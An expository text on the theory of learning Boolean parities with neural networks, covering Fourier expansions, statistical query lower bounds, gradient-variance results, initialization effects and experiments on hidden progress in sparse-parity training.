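# Gradient signal and learnability: sparse parities, staircase functions and hidden progress

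## Boolean targets, gradients and two explanations of what training finds

A neural network computes its output from an input and a list of numbers called weights. The loss measures how badly the network's outputs match the labels in the data. Gradient descent trains the network by starting from random weights and changing them in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss. For this to work, some setting of the weights must compute the desired function, and the steps must reach such a setting.

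Networks of moderate size can represent any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, point out that if gradient descent always found the best weights, it would learn every such function, which standard cryptographic assumptions rule out. So for some targets, a good network exists but training does not find it in reasonable time. Theorists study this gap mostly on functions of bits, where they can write down the gradient exactly.

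### Parities and the expansion of a function

A Boolean function here takes $n$ input bits, each +1 or −1, and returns +1 or −1. Inputs are uniform unless stated otherwise, meaning that each bit is an independent fair coin flip. The functions that matter most are parities. Choose a set $S$ of the bits and multiply them:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i .$$

The parity of a chosen set $S$ of bits is +1 when an even number of them are −1, and −1 otherwise. By convention, the parity of the empty set is the constant 1. In a sparse parity, $S$ contains $k$ of the $n$ input bits, with $k$ much smaller than $n$, and the learner does not know which ones.

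Every function on $n$ bits is a weighted sum of parities,

$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\,\chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\chi_S(x)],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. The weight $\hat f(S)$ is the Fourier coefficient of $f$ at $S$, and it is simply the correlation between $f$ and that one parity. Take as an example the function that returns the larger of two bits:

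| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_1x_2$ | $f(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The coefficient of the constant is the average of the last column, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = ½. For $x_1$, multiply the first and last columns row by row and average: (1 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = ½. The same sum gives ½ for $x_2$, and for $x_1x_2$ it gives (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −½. Hence

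$$f(x) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_1x_2 ,$$

and putting in any row of the table returns the right value. The squares of the four coefficients add up to 1. This holds for every function with values ±1 (Parseval's identity), so such a function cannot correlate strongly with many parities at once.

Distinct parities are uncorrelated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives a one-line argument. In the product $\chi_S\chi_T$, any bit in both sets appears twice and cancels because its square is 1, which leaves the product of the bits that belong to exactly one set. If $S$ and $T$ differ, at least one such bit remains. It is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other bits, so the product averages to zero.

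The accuracy of a guess at $S$ therefore gives no indication of which bits are correct until the guess matches $S$ completely. Suppose the labels come from bits 1, 2 and 3, and the guess is bits 1, 2 and 4. Two of the three bits are right, but the guess agrees with the label exactly when $x_3x_4 = 1$, which happens half the time. Its accuracy is 50 percent, the same as for a guess with no correct bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) build their study of sparse parities on this fact in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*.

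### Few examples, much computation

Very few examples are enough to identify the set. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$ there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 candidate sets. Each noiseless example eliminates any given wrong set with probability one half, because the wrong set's parity disagrees with the label half the time. The expected number of wrong sets remaining is about 0.6 after 15 examples and about 0.02 after 20. So about 15 examples suffice in principle, close to the base-2 logarithm of 19,600, which is 14.3. For general $n$ and $k$, the number of examples needed grows like $k \log n$.

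One way to find the surviving set is to try all candidates, which is easy for 19,600 but infeasible once $k$ is large, because the count grows roughly as $n^k$. If the labels are noiseless, there is a faster method. Rewriting +1 as 0 and −1 as 1 turns each example into a linear equation modulo 2, where the unknowns indicate which of the $n$ bits belong to $S$. Gaussian elimination, the school method for linear systems, then recovers $S$ in polynomial time from roughly $n$ examples. Random errors in the labels break this method. Barak and colleagues note the common belief that learning sparse parities from even slightly noisy labels takes on the order of $n^{ck}$ steps for some constant $c$, whatever the algorithm. The security of several cryptographic schemes depends on this assumption.

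Gradient descent does not perform Gaussian elimination on the networks people ordinarily train. What it can do depends on the information in the gradient.

### Population and sampled gradients

Write $f_w(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $w$, and take the squared loss $(f_w(x) - y)^2$ for an example with label $y$. The population gradient is the gradient of this loss averaged over the whole input distribution. Its coordinate for weight $w_i$ is

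$$2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f_w(x)\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right] \;-\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[y\,\frac{\partial f_w(x)}{\partial w_i}\right].$$

The first term depends only on the network and the inputs, so all information about the target is in the second term. That term is a correlation between the label and the derivative $\partial f_w / \partial w_i$, which the current weights determine. When the label is a parity, $y = \chi_S(x)$, the correlation is the derivative's Fourier coefficient at $S$.

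For a linear model, $f_w(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, the population gradient is identical for every parity target over a set $S$ of two or more bits. The derivative with respect to $w_i$ is the single bit $x_i$, which is itself a parity over one bit and therefore has zero correlation with any parity over two or more. A linear model could not represent the target anyway, but the same calculation applies to a network with nonlinear units. Its derivatives contain higher-order parities, so their coefficient at $S$ can be nonzero, and learning then depends on the size of that coefficient.

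Training uses a sampled gradient, the average over a batch of $B$ examples, rather than the population gradient. The random error in this average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$, so detecting a difference of size $\gamma$ between coordinates takes on the order of $1/\gamma^2$ examples. The gradient signal is the size of the target-dependent part of the gradient relative to this error. Halving the target-dependent part quadruples the number of examples needed to detect it.

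In online stochastic gradient descent (online SGD), every batch of $B$ examples is fresh, so each sampled gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient, and $T$ steps use $TB$ examples. Multi-pass training instead draws $m$ examples once and reuses them. Its gradients are those of the loss on these $m$ examples, and reducing that loss may not reduce the loss on new inputs, so training error and test error have to be tracked separately. For parities, the difference between the two methods is large, because identifying the target takes far less data than finding it by gradients, and online training needs new examples for every extra step.

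### The statistical query model

Lower bounds for gradient methods usually come from an idealized learner that never sees individual examples. In the statistical query (SQ) model, which Kearns introduced to study learning from noisy data, the learner submits a tolerance $\tau$ and a function $q(x,y)$ with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of $q$ over the data distribution to within $\tau$. Averaging $q$ over about $1/\tau^2$ real examples answers one such query. A correlational statistical query (CSQ) has the form $q(x,y) = y\,\phi(x)$, so it measures the correlation between the label and a function of the input. In the gradient of the squared loss, the term that depends on the target is one correlational query for each weight.

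For labels of ±1 the restriction costs nothing if the input distribution is known. Any query splits as

$$q(x,y) = \frac{q(x,1)+q(x,-1)}{2} + y\cdot\frac{q(x,1)-q(x,-1)}{2},$$

where the first part does not involve the target and the second is correlational. *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) credits this observation to Bshouty and Feldman. For real-valued labels it fails, as Zhao points out, since a general query may then average something like $y^2\phi(x)$ that no correlation reproduces. Sums of several parities have real-valued labels, so the two models can come apart there.

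Parities are the standard hard case in this model. A bounded query can correlate noticeably with only a few parities at a time, so most answers are indistinguishable from zero and rule out few candidates. Barak and colleagues state that learning sparse parities at constant noise therefore requires on the order of $n^k$ queries. For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, that is 125,000 queries, ignoring constant factors, whereas about 15 examples are enough to identify the set.

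Individual examples can be more useful than statistical queries even when the labels are noisy. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* considers parities over the first $O(\log n \log\log n)$ bits. There are more than polynomially many of these parities and no two correlate, so no SQ learner can learn them with polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance. However, a polynomial-time algorithm can learn them from individual noisy examples.

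These bounds do not always hold for actual training, because a gradient computed on one example, or on a small batch with precise arithmetic, carries information about those examples that an average with error $\tau$ would erase. Abbe and colleagues quantify this by clipping each gradient coordinate to the range from −1 to 1 and rounding it to multiples of $\rho$. When the batch size is below $1/(8\rho)$, SGD can simulate any learner that works from examples, including Gaussian elimination. When the batch is much larger than $\log(n)/\rho^2$, SGD is no more powerful than statistical queries. For a batch of 100, the first condition requires $\rho$ below 1/800, which 32-bit arithmetic easily meets. But the simulation uses a network designed to carry out the other algorithm's computation. On ordinary networks, an SQ bound gives a strong expectation of how much computation learning will take,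 which experiments have to confirm.

### Gradient path or solution volume

When a network fits its training data, many settings of its weights usually fit equally well, and most of them may do badly on new inputs. There are two broad explanations of why training ends at the settings it does.

On the first explanation, training learns the parts of the target that show up in the gradient, which depend on the initial weights, the architecture, the loss and the data. Learning those parts changes the weights, which may make further parts detectable. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) compares the functions $z_1z_2z_3$ and $z_1 + z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3$, where $z_1, z_2, z_3$ are three unknown bits among $n$. Both functions depend on all three bits, but in the training regime the paper analyses, a two-layer network can learn the second from a number of examples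 proportional to $n$ and cannot learn the first from that few. Other work on the "implicit bias" of gradient descent makes related claims about which solution training reaches. For instance, on data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent converges to the boundary with the widest margin.

The second explanation is that training finds the kind of solution that fills the most parameter space. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis in 2022. It holds that networks that generalize make up most of the region of weights that fit the training data, as measured by a fixed distribution such as a uniform one within a box. Nearly any method of reaching that region would then find a network that generalizes. They illustrated this with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until the training loss falls below a threshold. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained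 Neural Network at Random* (2025) reports their finding that Guess and Check generalizes similarly to gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

One reason good solutions take up more room is flatness. If the loss around one minimum is twice as flat along each of $N$ weights as around another, the first occupies $2^N$ times the volume, as *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) explains, and $N$ is large. Another reason is redundancy, since a small network that explains the data can sit inside a big one in a vast number of ways, with the spare weights free to vary. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) turns this into a theorem for networks with continuous weights. If a network of width $r_0$ and depth $\ell_0$ explains the labels, then a network of width $r$ and depth $\ell$, drawn uniformly from those that fit $m$ examples, errs on a new input with probability of order $r_0\,\ell_0\,r\,\ell/m$,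 up to logarithmic factors. The bound grows with $r$, while the number of weights grows with $r^2$. The bound is informative only once $m$ exceeds the numerator, and Madhow and Wang describe the sampling procedure as infeasible.

*Neural Redshift* (2024) gives a different explanation, based on how weights map to functions. Networks with random weights tend to compute simple functions even before training, and an architecture built without that tendency does not reproduce Chiang's results.

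In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) go further and call volume a consequence of this preference for simple functions. They object that "generalizing well" depends on data outside the training set, so volume is either circular or ill-defined as a basic explanation. This objection has force against loose versions of the claim, but it is weaker against a version that specifies the distribution over weights and measures the share of the fitting region each function occupies. From here on, "solution volume" means that share. Experimental tests have so far given mixed results.

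The two explanations are compatible, since a large region of solutions may also lie downhill from most starting points, but they cover different things. If the weights that compute a suitable function fill a fraction $p$ of the whole space, Guess and Check needs about $1/p$ draws to find one, while the number of examples needed for a good result scales with $\log(1/p)$. For a uniform draw over the three-bit sets above, where one draw in 19,600 succeeds, that is 19,600 draws and about 14 examples. The volume argument therefore concerns how much data a network must fit before we can trust it. It doesn't give a running time for gradient descent, which doesn't search by random draws.

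It helps to separate three questions: whether training reaches any solution, how long it takes, and which of several solutions it reaches. With unlimited fresh examples of a parity, every zero-error network computes the same function, so only the first two questions matter for learning the right rule. With a fixed sample, the third matters too. In the $n = 50$, $k = 3$ problem, about 19 wrong three-bit parities fit ten examples perfectly. With twenty examples, almost always none do, but about a billion parities over other subsets of the 50 bits still fit, as do many functions that are not parities. A network can therefore fit all twenty examples within seconds and still be right on only half of new inputs.

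## Parities over any subset of the bits: a target the gradient barely reveals

Now suppose the hidden set $S$ is equally likely to be any subset of the $n$ bits. There are $2^n$ candidates, more than a billion for $n = 30$, compared with 19,600 in the three-bit example. Gaussian elimination still finds $S$ quickly, and a small network can compute the parity, but gradient descent on an ordinary network makes no progress at about 30 bits.

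### Solving for the set with linear algebra

Each noiseless example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknowns $s_i$, where $s_i$ is 1 if bit $i$ belongs to $S$ and 0 otherwise. The unknowns for the input bits that are −1 add up to 1 when the label is −1 and to 0 when it is +1. Here are three examples with $n = 3$:

| Input | Label | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | $s_1 + s_2 = 1$ |
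| (+1, −1, −1) | −1 | $s_2 + s_3 = 1$ |
| (−1, −1, −1) | +1 | $s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = 0$ |

Adding the top and bottom equations cancels $s_1$ and $s_2$, because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, and leaves $s_3 = 1$. The middle equation then gives $s_2 = 0$ and the top one gives $s_1 = 1$, so $S$ contains bits 1 and 3.

Elimination on $n$ bits takes on the order of $n^3$ steps. Often $n$ examples are too few, because some equations may follow from others. There are fewer than $2^n$ wrong sets, and each example halves the expected number that remain, so the probability that any survives $m$ examples is below $2^{n-m}$. *The subset parity learning problem*, a forum post on this case, uses $2n$ examples. For $n = 30$, that is 60 examples, with a failure probability below one in a billion. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, note that $n$ plus a multiple of $\log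 n$ examples is enough.

The parity is also easy to represent, because it depends only on the sum of the bits in $S$. With $k = 3$, sums of −3, −1, 1 and 3 give parities of −1, +1, −1 and +1. A network can reproduce this zigzag with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs its weighted sum of the inputs when that sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) state in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that $k+1$ units suffice and can have weights of moderate size.

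Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks of this kind on random parities. They used $10n$ hidden units, several times more than the parity requires, and the hinge loss, which penalizes outputs that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $n$ grew. At around $n = 30$, it remained no better than guessing for as long as they could reasonably train.

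### How much of the gradient depends on the target

Their explanation starts from the part of the population gradient that depends on the target. For a parity target and the squared loss, the $i$-th coordinate of that part is, up to a constant factor, the Fourier coefficient $\hat g_i(S)$ of the derivative $g_i = \partial f_w/\partial w_i$.

Parseval's identity holds for real-valued functions too, except that the squared coefficients then sum to the function's mean square rather than to 1. Dividing by the number of parities gives the average squared signal over all possible targets:

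$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S}\hat g_i(S)^2 \;=\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[g_i(x)^2]}{2^n}.$$

The typical signal is the square root of this, or the derivative's root-mean-square size divided by $2^{n/2}$. For $n = 30$ the divisor is 32,768, so the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ is about 3 parts in 100,000 of the derivative's size, and adding two more input bits halves it.

Summing over the weights gives the theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be any family of mutually uncorrelated targets, each with mean square at most 1, and let $G^2$ bound the mean squared length of the vector of derivatives $g_i$. If the target is a random member of $\mathcal{H}$, then at any fixed weights the variance of the population gradient is at most $G^2/|\mathcal{H}|$. There are $2^n$ parities on $n$ bits, so for them the bound is $G^2/2^n$.

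The same bound holds for the hinge loss and other classification losses that depend only on the product of output and label, provided their slope never exceeds 1. Because the label is ±1, the derivative of such a loss is the sum of a term that doesn't depend on the label and a term multiplied by the label. A statistical query splits in the same way, and Parseval's identity then applies to the second term.

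The derivation doesn't use the network's depth or width. A larger network can have larger derivatives, but the signal stays the same fraction of them. The effect also doesn't depend on the inputs being bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues cite a similar bound for targets that apply a periodic function, such as a cosine, to a weighted sum of real-valued inputs. If the input distribution is smooth, the variance of the gradient again falls exponentially, both in the number of inputs and in the size of the weights in that sum.

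Some targets can be exceptions to the average. For one weight, at most 10,000 sets can have a coefficient above 1 percent of the derivative's size, because the squared coefficients sum to the square of that size (Parseval's identity). With $n = 60$, there are about $10^{18}$ sets in total. In ordinary networks the exceptions tend to be small sets, so parities with small $k$ are a separate, easier case.

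Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues doubted that the failure comes from local minima, points where every small change of the weights raises the loss even though better weights exist elsewhere. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) supports them with a result on tree tensor networks, which combine bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. For the parity of all $n$ bits, these networks have no such minima with minimum norm, the kind the paper studies. From one partly trained state a descending path exists, but every such path has order at least $n/2$. Roughly, this means that near the start the loss falls only as the $n/2$-th power of the distance moved. At $n = 30$, a move of 0.1 would lower the loss by something like $10^{-15}$.

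### Sampling noise, rounding and what the bound proves

Training estimates this signal by averaging $y\,g_i(x)$ over a batch of $B$ examples. Since $y^2 = 1$, the sampling error is the derivative's root-mean-square size divided by $\sqrt{B}$. With a batch of 64, the error is one eighth of the derivative's size, which at $n = 30$ is 4,096 times the typical signal. The error falls to the size of the typical signal only at $B = 2^n$, the number of distinct inputs, which is about a billion for $n = 30$.

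Small steps don't avoid the problem. While the weights have barely moved, $T$ steps on fresh batches of size $B$ average the gradient over $TB$ examples, and $TB$ must still be of order $2^n$ for the signal to match the noise.

Sampling noise explains the stall near $n = 30$ better than limited precision does. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 6 parts in 100 million, far below the typical signal of 3 parts in 100,000 at this size. The signal drops below the rounding error only for $n$ above 48.

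A small signal at each fixed setting of the weights does not by itself prove that a whole training run fails, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that every gradient reaches the algorithm with an arbitrary error of size up to $\varepsilon$. Whenever the true gradient lies within $\varepsilon$ of the average over targets, the algorithm may receive that average instead, which contains no information about $S$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gradient lies further away for at most a fraction $G^2/(2^n\varepsilon^2)$ of targets. This fraction grows at most $T$-fold over $T$ steps, so until $T$ approaches $2^n\varepsilon^2/G^2$, the run is the same for most targets.

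An arbitrary error is a pessimistic model of noise, because it can hide exactly the informative part. Abbe and Sandon replace it with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, added to the weights at each step. They compare training on the true labels with training on coin-flip labels and show that the resulting weights are almost indistinguishable. If gradients come from fresh batches of size $B$, the probability of predicting a new label correctly is at most

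$$\frac12 + \frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1B + C\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $J$ is the sum of the sizes of the updates made when training on coin-flip labels, and $C$ is the average squared correlation between two independently drawn targets. For random subsets $C = 2^{-n}$, because two parities correlate only if their subsets are the same. $J/\sigma$ grows only polynomially with $n$ when the network, the number of steps and the other settings do. If the batch size then grows faster than any polynomial, accuracy falls to one half.

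They also prove a sharper version for parities. Full gradient descent on a network of polynomial size, with fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps and noise of variance at least $2^{-n/10}$, cannot beat guessing by more than $2^{-n/10}$ once $n$ is large enough. At $n = 300$, the bound covers runs of up to about a billion steps. At $n = 30$ it would cover only runs of fewer than eight, so the theorem describes how the difficulty grows but cannot by itself explain the 2017 experiment. The theorem assumes noise in the weight updates, not the labels, and this noise can be exponentially small. Noise that small in the data would not affect Gaussian elimination.

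Both results depend on the target being random and on noise, rounding or large batches limiting what the algorithm can read from a gradient.

### Networks on which SGD emulates another algorithm

With a batch of one example, the term $1/B$ in the bound above equals 1, so the bound is vacuous. Abbe and Sandon show that learning can in fact succeed in this case, by constructing polynomial-size networks on which SGD with single examples can match any polynomial-time learner.

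The construction uses the network as a computer, in which some parts carry out fixed computations and others act as memory. The starting weights make an SGD step on one example write the intended values into memory and leave the rest intact. They do not depend on $S$ and can be computed in polynomial time. An example the network already predicts correctly produces no update, which would skew the stored data. Extra random input bits correct for this in general, but for parities the algorithm can instead work with examples of a single label. The scheme tolerates noise that shrinks only polynomially with $n$, a level at which any statistical query algorithm fails.

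The variance bound still holds for these networks, but it concerns the gradient averaged over all inputs, not the gradient on a few examples. Abbe and colleagues found a precision threshold for full-batch gradient descent, which reuses the same $m$ examples at every step, similar to their thresholds for SGD in the previous section. Full-batch gradient descent can also simulate any learner that works from $m$ examples if the rounding unit is finer than $1/(8m)$. For the 60 examples that elimination needs at $n = 30$, this threshold is 1/480.

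*The subset parity learning problem*, which uses parity to question the view of SGD as Bayesian sampling, therefore goes too far when it claims that no polynomial-size architecture trained with SGD can learn these parities. Its argument works for algorithms that see only noisy averages. For SGD on small batches, the accurate claim is only that ordinary architectures with ordinary random weights have shown no sign of learning large random parities, and that the emulating networks would have to be built deliberately.

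### One parity fixed in advance

The bounds for random targets don't apply to a single fixed parity. An algorithm can output a known target without looking at any data, so no bound that holds for all algorithms can show that one particular parity is hard to learn. Yet ordinary networks also fail to learn the parity of all the bits, where there is no unknown subset to find.

Abbe and Sandon ran a version of this test with pictures. Each image was a 13 × 13 grid in which every square was black with probability one half, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on 1,000 images, learned to fit them but did no better than chance on new ones. Gaussian elimination on the 169 squares would have needed about 340 images.

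The random-target bound also applies to any particular set of intermediate size, because of symmetry. If the starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, a fully connected network treats all input positions alike, so a given set of 15 bits out of 30 is no easier to learn than a random set of that size. There are about 155 million such sets, enough for the bound to be useful. It isn't useful for sets of 29 or 30 bits, because there are only 30 of the former and one of the latter.

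Shoshani and Shamir therefore study a particular training method instead of a family of targets. They take a network with one hidden layer of $r$ ReLU units, start it from Gaussian weights, and train it by gradient descent on the population loss, with Gaussian noise added at each step. The loss is the correlation loss $-\mathbb{E}[f_w(x)\,\chi_S(x)]$, which is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity exactly. They prove that, with high probability, the loss stays within $e^{-k/18}$ of zero unless the number of steps or the width is exponential in $k$.

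In this setting, the gradient for a hidden unit depends on how well the unit's on/off state correlates with the parity. The unit is on when $w\cdot x + b > 0$. Ignoring the bias $b$, the relevant quantity is

$$c_S(w) = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\chi_S(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{w\cdot x>0\}\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Shoshani and Shamir show that for Gaussian $w$ the average of $c_S(w)^2$ is below $6e^{-k/4}$.

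The proof writes the square as a product over two independent inputs $x$ and $x'$ and averages over $w$ first. The probability that a random $w$ has positive inner products with both inputs depends only on the angle between them, and so only on $x\cdot x'/n$. When this probability is expanded in powers of $x\cdot x'/n$, the $j$th power involves only parities of at most $j$ bits. Powers below $k$ are therefore uncorrelated with a parity of $k$ bits and drop out, and the remaining terms are exponentially small.

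Not every $w$ gives a small correlation. If all $n$ weights are equal, the unit computes the majority of the bits, and its correlation with the parity of all the bits shrinks only like $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 101 bits, this correlation is about 0.04 in absolute value, compared with a root-mean-square value below 0.00001 for Gaussian weights. Good starting points exist, but Gaussian sampling almost never produces them, and the random steps of the noisy dynamics do not lead to them.

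The constants in the theorem are large. With 2,501 hidden units (the smallest width in the construction above for 2,500 bits), unit noise and a million steps, the theorem requires $k$ to be at least about 2,240. It therefore applies to the parity of 2,500 bits, but does not apply to parities of 30 or 169 bits. The proof also requires the distribution of the weights to remain spherically symmetric during training, which restricts it to the correlation loss and symmetric noise. For the squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir have a similar result only for a single ReLU unit.

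### Starting from weights of +1 or −1

The majority vote suggests that different initial weights might help. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Learning High-Degree Parities*, proved that they do for the parity of all the bits and for almost-full parities, which leave out only a fixed number of bits as $n$ grows. They set each initial first-layer weight to +1 or −1 by a coin flip and showed that a two-layer ReLU network of polynomial width then learns such a parity to perfect accuracy in polynomially many steps.

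For the parity of all the bits, a short calculation shows why. Since $w_i^2 = 1$,

$$\prod_{i=1}^n x_i \;=\; \Big(\prod_{i=1}^n w_i\Big)\prod_{i=1}^n (w_i x_i).$$

Each product $w_ix_i$ is ±1, and the hidden unit receives their sum, $w\cdot x$. This sum determines how many of the products are −1, and hence the sign of $\prod w_ix_i$. The parity is therefore a function of the unit's input, up to a sign that is constant for each unit. With suitable biases, every unit's correlation with the target has magnitude of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and a single population-gradient step on the output weights with the correlation loss combines the units into a correct classifier.

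The proof requires a hidden layer with on the order of $n^4$ ReLU units, or $n^2$ if each unit's output is capped at 5. For $n = 50$, ignoring constants, that is about 6 million ReLU units or 2,500 capped ones. If the parity leaves out two bits, the proof requires on the order of $n^6$ ReLU units.

None of this holds with Gaussian starting weights. For parities of at least half the bits, the 2025 paper proves that when noisy gradient descent with the correlation loss trains any two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size for polynomially many steps, accuracy stays exponentially close to that of random guessing. The proof uses the distance, at the start of training, between the population gradient on the true labels and the gradient on random labels. If the mean squared distance stays below $\varepsilon$ when Gaussian noise perturbs the starting weights, then accuracy after $T$ steps is at most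 $\tfrac12 + T\sqrt{\varepsilon}/(2\tau)$, where $\tau$ is the noise level in training. For Gaussian weights and high-degree parities, $\varepsilon$ is exponentially small in $n$.

The two initializations can share the same architecture, loss and data, and the same weight settings compute the parity in both cases. Whether training reaches one of those settings in reasonable time depends on the starting weights. The two results also separate gradient descent from statistical queries in a new direction, because a single known parity is trivial in the statistical query model but noisy gradient descent from Gaussian weights cannot learn it.

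Intermediate cases between the two starts give each weight a value of ±1 plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. For the parity of all the bits, the paper proves that learning succeeds when $\sigma$ is at most of order $1/n$ and fails when $\sigma$ exceeds some constant. The range between these bounds is open. When all the weights are ±1, the possible values of the sum $w\cdot x$ are 2 apart. Noise in the weights shifts the sum by about $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, so a rough guess is that the sum stops determining the parity once $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is comparable to 2.

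Experiments are consistent with this. With $n = 50$, the researchers trained a network with three hidden layers of 512, 512 and 64 units by SGD on the hinge loss, updating all layers. Accuracy fell as $\sigma$ rose, with some learning at 0.1 and 0.2, where $\sigma\sqrt{n}$ is about 0.7 and 1.4. With more input bits, even these noise levels prevented learning. The pattern was the same whether the network trained on fresh examples or a fixed training set.

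Learning also failed when a fifth, a third or half of the ±1 starting weights were set to zero, and when the starting weights were drawn from −2, −1, 1 and 2. A first-layer unit with weight zero on some bit does not depend on that bit, so it has no correlation with the parity of all the bits. With weights of different sizes, inputs of opposite parity can give the same sum.

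## Sparse parities: steady progress behind a flat loss curve

Ordinary networks learn the parity when the hidden set contains only a few bits. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of network on sparse parities and found that training time grew roughly in line with the statistical query bound. In most runs, loss and accuracy stayed at chance level for a long time and then improved suddenly. In their explanation, a small difference between gradient coordinates makes the relevant weights grow from the start, but this growth barely affects accuracy until late in the run.

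### Which networks learned, and how quickly

The main experiments used online SGD on 15 architecture settings. Six were networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 units, with either ReLU or $x^k$ as the activation function. Another eight used a single unit whose activation function, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, let it compute a parity by itself. The last was a PolyNet, which multiplies $k$ linear functions of the input.

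Barak and colleagues tried each setting with $n$ = 10, 20 and 30, $k$ = 2, 3 and 4, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of starting weights and three loss functions. All 13,365 combinations met the criterion for success, which was that for at least one of four learning rates, at least 20 percent of 25 runs reached perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps.

Five successful runs out of 25 is a lenient standard, especially with a choice of learning rates, but lucky guessing could not meet it even once. With large enough batches, nearly all runs converged. Three other settings were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Two were networks with only $k$ hidden units, the minimum for representing the parity. The third was a small transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which also needed Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step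 size for each weight.

The number of steps to convergence was at most about $c\,n^{\alpha k}$, where $c$ and $\alpha$ are small constants that depend on the architecture. Finer measurements with $n$ from 10 to 40 and $k$ from 2 to 8 gave the same pattern for small $n$. The networks came close to the statistical query bound, which is of order $n^k$, in that their exponent was also proportional to $k$, although $\alpha$ need not equal 1.

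Nothing in the architecture or the starting weights favors sparse functions, and the smaller networks could not have succeeded with their initial features, so training has to change their hidden layer. For a linear classifier on $D$ fixed features to handle every possible set, $D$ times the squared length of its weight vector must be at least of order $\binom{n}{k}$, the number of sets. With $n = 30$ and $k = 4$, there are 27,405 sets, and a network of 10 ReLU units has only 320 weights and biases.

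The labels in these runs were noiseless, so Barak and colleagues flipped labels at random to test whether the networks were somehow carrying out Gaussian elimination, which would fail on noisy labels. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, a network of 100 ReLU units still learned the parity when 49 percent of the labels were wrong. Noise at this level shrinks every correlation with the label to 2 percent of its noiseless value, so a method based on correlations would still work but should need about 2,500 times as many examples.

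### The Fourier gap

The simplest example is a single ReLU unit with no bias and all $n$ weights equal to 1. One such unit cannot compute a parity, but its population gradient reveals $S$. Under the correlation loss, the gradient for weight $w_i$ is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\chi_S(x)\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\{x_1+\dots+x_n>0\}\right].$$

If bit $i$ is in $S$, then $x_i$ cancels in the product $\chi_S(x)\,x_i$, leaving the parity of the other $k-1$ relevant bits. If bit $i$ is irrelevant, the product is a parity of $k+1$ bits. For odd $n$, the indicator equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{Maj}(x)$, where $\mathrm{Maj}$ is the majority vote of the bits. Each gradient coordinate is therefore $-\tfrac12$ times the Fourier coefficient of $\mathrm{Maj}$ for a set of $k-1$ bits if the weight is relevant, or $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant.

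For $n = 5$ and $k = 2$, we can find both coefficients by counting. The bit $x_1$ affects the majority only when the other four bits split two against two, which happens for 6 of their 16 patterns, and the majority then equals $x_1$. In all other cases the majority doesn't depend on $x_1$, so their correlation averages to zero. The coefficient on one bit is therefore 6/16 = 3/8.

For the parity $x_1x_2x_3$, only the same six patterns contribute, but each now counts with the sign of $x_2x_3$. The bits $x_2$ and $x_3$ are equal in two of the patterns and different in four, so the coefficient is (2 − 4)/16 = −1/8. With a step size $\eta$, one step of gradient descent has these effects:

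| Weight | Coefficient of majority | Gradient | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant bit | 3/8 (one bit) | −3/16 | $+3\eta/16$ |
| Irrelevant bit | −1/8 (three bits) | +1/16 | $-\eta/16$ |

After one step, the two relevant weights are larger than the other three.

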